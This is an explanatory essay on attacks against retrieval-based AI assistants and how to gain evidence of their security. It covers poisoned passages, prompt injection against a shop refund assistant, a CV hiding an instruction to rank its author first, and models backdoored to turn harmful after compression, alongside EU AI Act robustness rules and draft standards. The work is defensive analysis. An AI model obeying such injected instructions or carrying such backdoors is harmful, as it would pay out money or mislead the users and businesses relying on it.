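The same question can retrieve different passages within minutes. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) sent each of 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search feature, three times in a row. The answers differed between runs, mainly because the system retrieved different material. The study wasn't about attacks, but its result is a problem for certificates, since a proof about one set of ten passages doesn't cover the next set. A live system could recalculate the voting margin for each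 question without knowing the right answer, and warn the user when the margin is small.

People ask online communities about things that official pages rarely cover, such as what living with a diagnosis is like from week to week. A defence that ignores public contributions would lose the answers. In the same study, Goyal and colleagues found that Reddit Answers already favours prominent comments and formal, directive language over personal experience, and that its summaries then remove much of the first-person voice. Blocking user-written sites, a defence tested in the deep-research study, would remove these personal accounts entirely. Majority voting could also discard useful reports, because a customer with an unusual product problem may be the only person to mention it. A defence therefore can't safely treat every lone claim as an attack, even though a genuine claim may look just like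 a planted one.

### Training, proof and access

In a RAG system, robust training could produce retrievers that resist gibberish, generators that ignore planted instructions, and contradiction models that are harder to fool. But it can't train a generator to detect a false but plausible return deadline when nothing in the passage reveals the error.

RobustRAG's proven guarantee offers stronger assurance because it holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the system. But the guarantee is narrow, since it works best for short factual questions with several independent sources and depends on someone keeping the number of planted passages low.

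CaMeL and similar designs limit the system around the model, but they don't stop an agent from repeating a false passage. Limiting who can write to the collection is a more useful defence against false passages. Suppose a shop reserves seven of the ten places in its retrieval results for pages that only its staff can edit. Even if all three public passages are malicious, the right answer wins the vote as long as at least four staff pages support it and the other staff pages abstain. Ordinary code can enforce the quota, so the proof no longer depends on a guess about how many retrieved passages an attacker controls.

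The shop still has to protect its staff accounts and keep those pages correct. The quota also doesn't help with questions that only the public can answer, such as how hard it is to get a refund in practice. For those questions, the assistant could show several customers' reports separately, with links, so that readers can judge them.

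## What evidence would justify trusting a deployed system?

Suppose a shop wants to launch a support assistant that reads public web pages and can issue refunds. If the developer promises only that it is "secure against prompt injection", the shop can't check the promise, because it leaves out who the attacker is and how often she can try. The shop could test a claim such as "fewer than 1% of attackers will succeed under the conditions in the table".

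| What the claim must state | Example for the refund assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Task | Answering customers' questions and refunding orders at one shop |
| Attacker | Someone who has a customer account, knows the design and can edit public pages that the assistant reads |
| Attempts | 100 per attacker |
| Harm if an attack succeeds | A refund of up to $50 that the shop doesn't owe |
| Expiry | Six months, or sooner if the model, its instructions, its tools or the refund limit change |

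People often overlook that evidence of trustworthiness can become outdated when a system changes. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) lists changes in evolving systems among the main unsolved problems in judging whether AI is trustworthy. Even a change meant only to save money can invalidate a test. Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters as less precise numbers (quantisation). Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can prepare a model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once compressed, so a test of the full model would miss the problem.

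### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
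| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The claim about the refund assistant holds only if attacks succeed no more than about once in 10,000 attempts. Showing this takes about 30,000 test attacks, even if they all fail, because a system with a true attack success rate of one in 10,000 would still resist all 30,000 about 5% of the time.

Real attempts usually aren't independent. Some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts can help an attacker less than the formula predicts, as in the Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. And testing with 30,000 attempts copied from last year's attacks provides little evidence of how this assistant would handle a new attack designed for it.

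The shop also has to account for the number of attackers. If 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of succeeding, about ten will succeed.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark score | How well a system resists a fixed set of attacks, compared with others tested in the same way | Whether it resists an attack designed for it |
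| Adversarial testing by outsiders | That a working attack exists, and roughly how much effort it took to find | That no attack exists |
| Proof under stated limits | That no attack within those limits can succeed | Whether real attackers will stay within them |
| Incident records | What real attackers did and what it cost | Attacks that nobody noticed or reported |

A bad benchmark score is more informative than a good one. The shop can immediately reject an assistant that obeys instructions copied from a public list, but ignoring them all only shows that an assistant can pass the easiest test. Scores are also hard to compare. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in this field are "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods. The attack rates in developers' system cards can help the shop choose between models, but nobody measured them on its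 refund tool.

Outsiders can attack the actual product. According to Vassilev and colleagues, some developers of models and applications now do structured red teaming before release, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. Companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and Anthropic announced in 2024 that it was expanding one for model safety. Gray Swan's public contests serve a similar purpose.

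An unclaimed bounty is some evidence that finding an attack takes more work than the reward is worth. But if the reward is $1,000 and a criminal could make $500,000 from the same flaw, the people best able to find it may not report it. The bounty's rules also matter. Google treated planted support numbers as out of scope for its programme, so a lack of paid reports about them would not be evidence that the system resists them.

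Proofs are stronger evidence, but only for what they cover. RobustRAG's guarantee, for instance, holds only if the attacker has planted just a few passages. It's usually easier to prove something about the ordinary code around a model than about the model itself. A program that limits payouts to $2,000 a day is short enough for an engineer to check completely, and the limit holds even if an attacker controls everything the model writes.

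Of the four kinds of evidence, only incident records describe real attackers. They are also the easiest to misread, since a year without recorded incidents may only mean that nobody looked. A company that reports no incidents therefore needs to describe how it searched for them, but there is no settled format for such reports yet. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists international standards on reporting AI incidents and on testing AI as still under development in July 2026.

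### What NIST says about known defences

NIST's taxonomy is voluntary guidance, and Vassilev and colleagues deliberately don't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept. But they are frank about the limits of the available defences. Most defences are supported only by test results, and some theoretical results suggest that better engineering won't completely overcome these limits.

One result is that if training makes an unwanted behaviour rarer without removing it, some prompt will still trigger it. Another is that no model-based detector can block every forbidden output. Tramèr has shown that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, so a developer can't avoid the difficulty of robust classification by building a detector instead.

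These results show that attacks exist, but not whether anyone can afford to find them. An attacker is unlikely to spend a million dollars on computation to find a prompt that works against a kettle shop's system. Vassilev and colleagues similarly defend testing before release because it can prevent many attacks and make the rest too difficult for most attackers. But they suggest that organisations may need more than testing if a model has dangerous abilities or people rely on it for high-stakes decisions. They say designers could assume that prompt injection will happen and split the work between models with different permissions.

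They also want developers to try to break their own defences, and to measure robustness and usefulness together. Suppose one defence stops 90% of attacks and lets the assistant complete 80% of its tasks, while another stops 95% of attacks but lets it complete only 60%. Neither is better overall, and a developer who reports only the percentage of attacks stopped hides the trade-off. A defence that stops 95% of attacks and lets the assistant complete 85% of its tasks is better than both.

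### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Providers must design "high-risk" systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of high-risk systems, including software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who can get a loan.

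The Act covers accidental errors and faults under robustness and attacks by outsiders under cybersecurity, in separate paragraphs. A provider may handle errors and faults with backups or fail-safe plans. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both, which is one reason the law and the research are hard to match up.

For attacks, the provider's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

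- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components
- adversarial examples, defined as inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

The plain-language summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page mentions only measures to prevent attacks. The binding text is more realistic because it also covers what happens after prevention fails. It sets no maximum attack success rate and no number of attempts that a system must withstand, but it requires the Commission to encourage other organisations to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

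### The new dates and the missing standards

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. If a provider follows a "harmonised" standard, the authorities presume it has met the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published one standard, on quality management. The rest are still in development.

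The most important standard here is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity. The standards bodies sent the draft out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page lists its publication date as 12 January 2027. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after publication, the Commission must review a standard and list it in the EU's Official Journal before following it brings the legal benefit. If the January date holds, the first duties will apply less than eleven months after publication.

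To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary measure that lets them skip the final vote on a draft standard if the consultation goes well. They then leave any comments for the next version. This is reasonable in a field that changes so fast, but the first version of a standard might include faults that somebody has already pointed out.

The dates won't move automatically if the standards are late again. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that lawmakers chose fixed dates and warns companies not to plan on another extension. It also explains that a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities are treated separately. A private employer could therefore keep using a CV-sorting tool that went on the market in November 2027 for years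 outside Article 15, with its design unchanged while attackers improved.

### Can a law demand robustness that nobody can guarantee?

One objection to Article 15 is that it requires companies to solve a problem that researchers haven't solved. The article doesn't quantify "appropriate", so a provider may learn what it means from a regulator or a court only after an attack. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) compared the provisions with recent machine-learning research and found shortcomings and legal difficulties that they hope standards will address.

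CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the May 2026 draft of prEN 18282, states that nobody can eliminate every risk and that its measures don't guarantee protection against all attacks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation.

That flexibility creates a different risk, that a provider could comply on paper by assuming a weak attacker and testing only against that. The draft has clauses on attacker knowledge, red teaming, events that trigger new tests, and acceptance criteria. These are the right subjects, but much depends on how strict the final wording is. The draft's definitions are uneven. It defines an adversarial example as a *small* change to a typical input, the narrow view that Gilmer and colleagues criticised in 2018. But it separately covers prompt injection, which Article 15 does not name,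 and it counts the poisoning of retrieved data as data poisoning.

Supporters of the law can reply that Article 15 regulates systems and not just models. For example, if a tool sorts job applications, an applicant can hide an instruction in her CV telling the model to rank her first. No provider can guarantee that the model will ignore it, but the provider can strip out invisible text, test the tool with planted instructions, and have a person read the CVs at the top of the list. If no combination of measures makes the risk acceptable, the provider shouldn't sell the tool for that purpose, which is a normal result for a safety law.

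Legal pressure can also lead companies to pay for stronger assurance. Vassilev and colleagues note that engineers in fields such as avionics and cryptography have formal methods for proving that software behaves correctly, but the high cost means they use them mainly where regulations require it. A company has little reason to pay for such proofs if its competitors don't have to.

The case for the law seems stronger, provided that authorities check how a company tested its system and not just whether it has a report. Every company could today meet a requirement to state the attacker, the number of attempts and the success rate, even though none can offer a guarantee.

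### Should the shop launch its refund assistant?

A shop's refund assistant doesn't resemble the Commission's high-risk examples, so Article 15 probably doesn't apply to it. The shop could still follow the draft standard, which its drafters say can also apply to systems that aren't high-risk. But the shop mostly has to decide for itself what evidence is enough to trust the assistant.

Suppose the assistant would save $300 a day in staff time. In the simplest design, the model can approve refunds of up to $500, and its only protections are its training and a filter. The shop invites outsiders to attack a copy that uses play money, and 10 of their 1,000 attempts succeed. At that rate, a fraudster who tries 100 times has roughly a 63% chance of getting a refund. The shop can absorb one $500 loss, but if the same wording works from 1,000 accounts before anyone notices, it loses $500,000, about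 four and a half years of savings. The shop should reject this design, even though 99% of the attacks failed.

A better design puts ordinary code between the model and the money:

- The code pays only for a real order that the shop hasn't already refunded, and only to the card that paid for it.
- If the warehouse has scanned a returned item, the code approves the refund without asking the model.
- The model can approve a refund without a return, for instance when a kettle arrives broken, but only up to $50 per order and $2,000 a day across all customers.
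- Staff handle everything else, and each morning they review the refunds that the model approved.

The web pages need a separate restriction. As in the dual-LLM design, a second model with no tools reads them, and nothing it writes can trigger a refund. If a page reports that a manufacturer has recalled a kettle, a staff member confirms the recall once, and the code then applies it to everyone who bought that kettle.

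An attacker who gains complete control of the model can take at most $2,000 a day, and the staff have a chance to catch her the next morning. With savings of $300 a day, the shop would break even if somebody took the full amount about once a week. It therefore needs only modest evidence about the model, enough to be confident that this will happen much less often, but much better evidence about the code. For example, engineers should check that two refunds requested at the same moment can't together exceed the daily limit.

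The design has drawbacks. An attacker who uses up the daily limit forces honest customers to wait for a person. The limit also doesn't prevent false answers, so the assistant should take support numbers and return deadlines from the shop's own records, never from a public page. The comparison with staff savings is valid only because the shop would be losing its own money. If the assistant could also reveal customers' addresses, the customers would bear the harm, and the shop couldn't justify it by its savings on staff.

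With those restrictions, the shop can reasonably launch. It could start with a limit of $200 a day and raise it after a month if the morning reviews find little fraud. It should also decide in advance what would make it switch off the model's refunds, such as unexplained losses of more than $500 in a week. When its supplier replaces the model, the shop should return to the lower limit until outsiders have tested the new one by attacking it.
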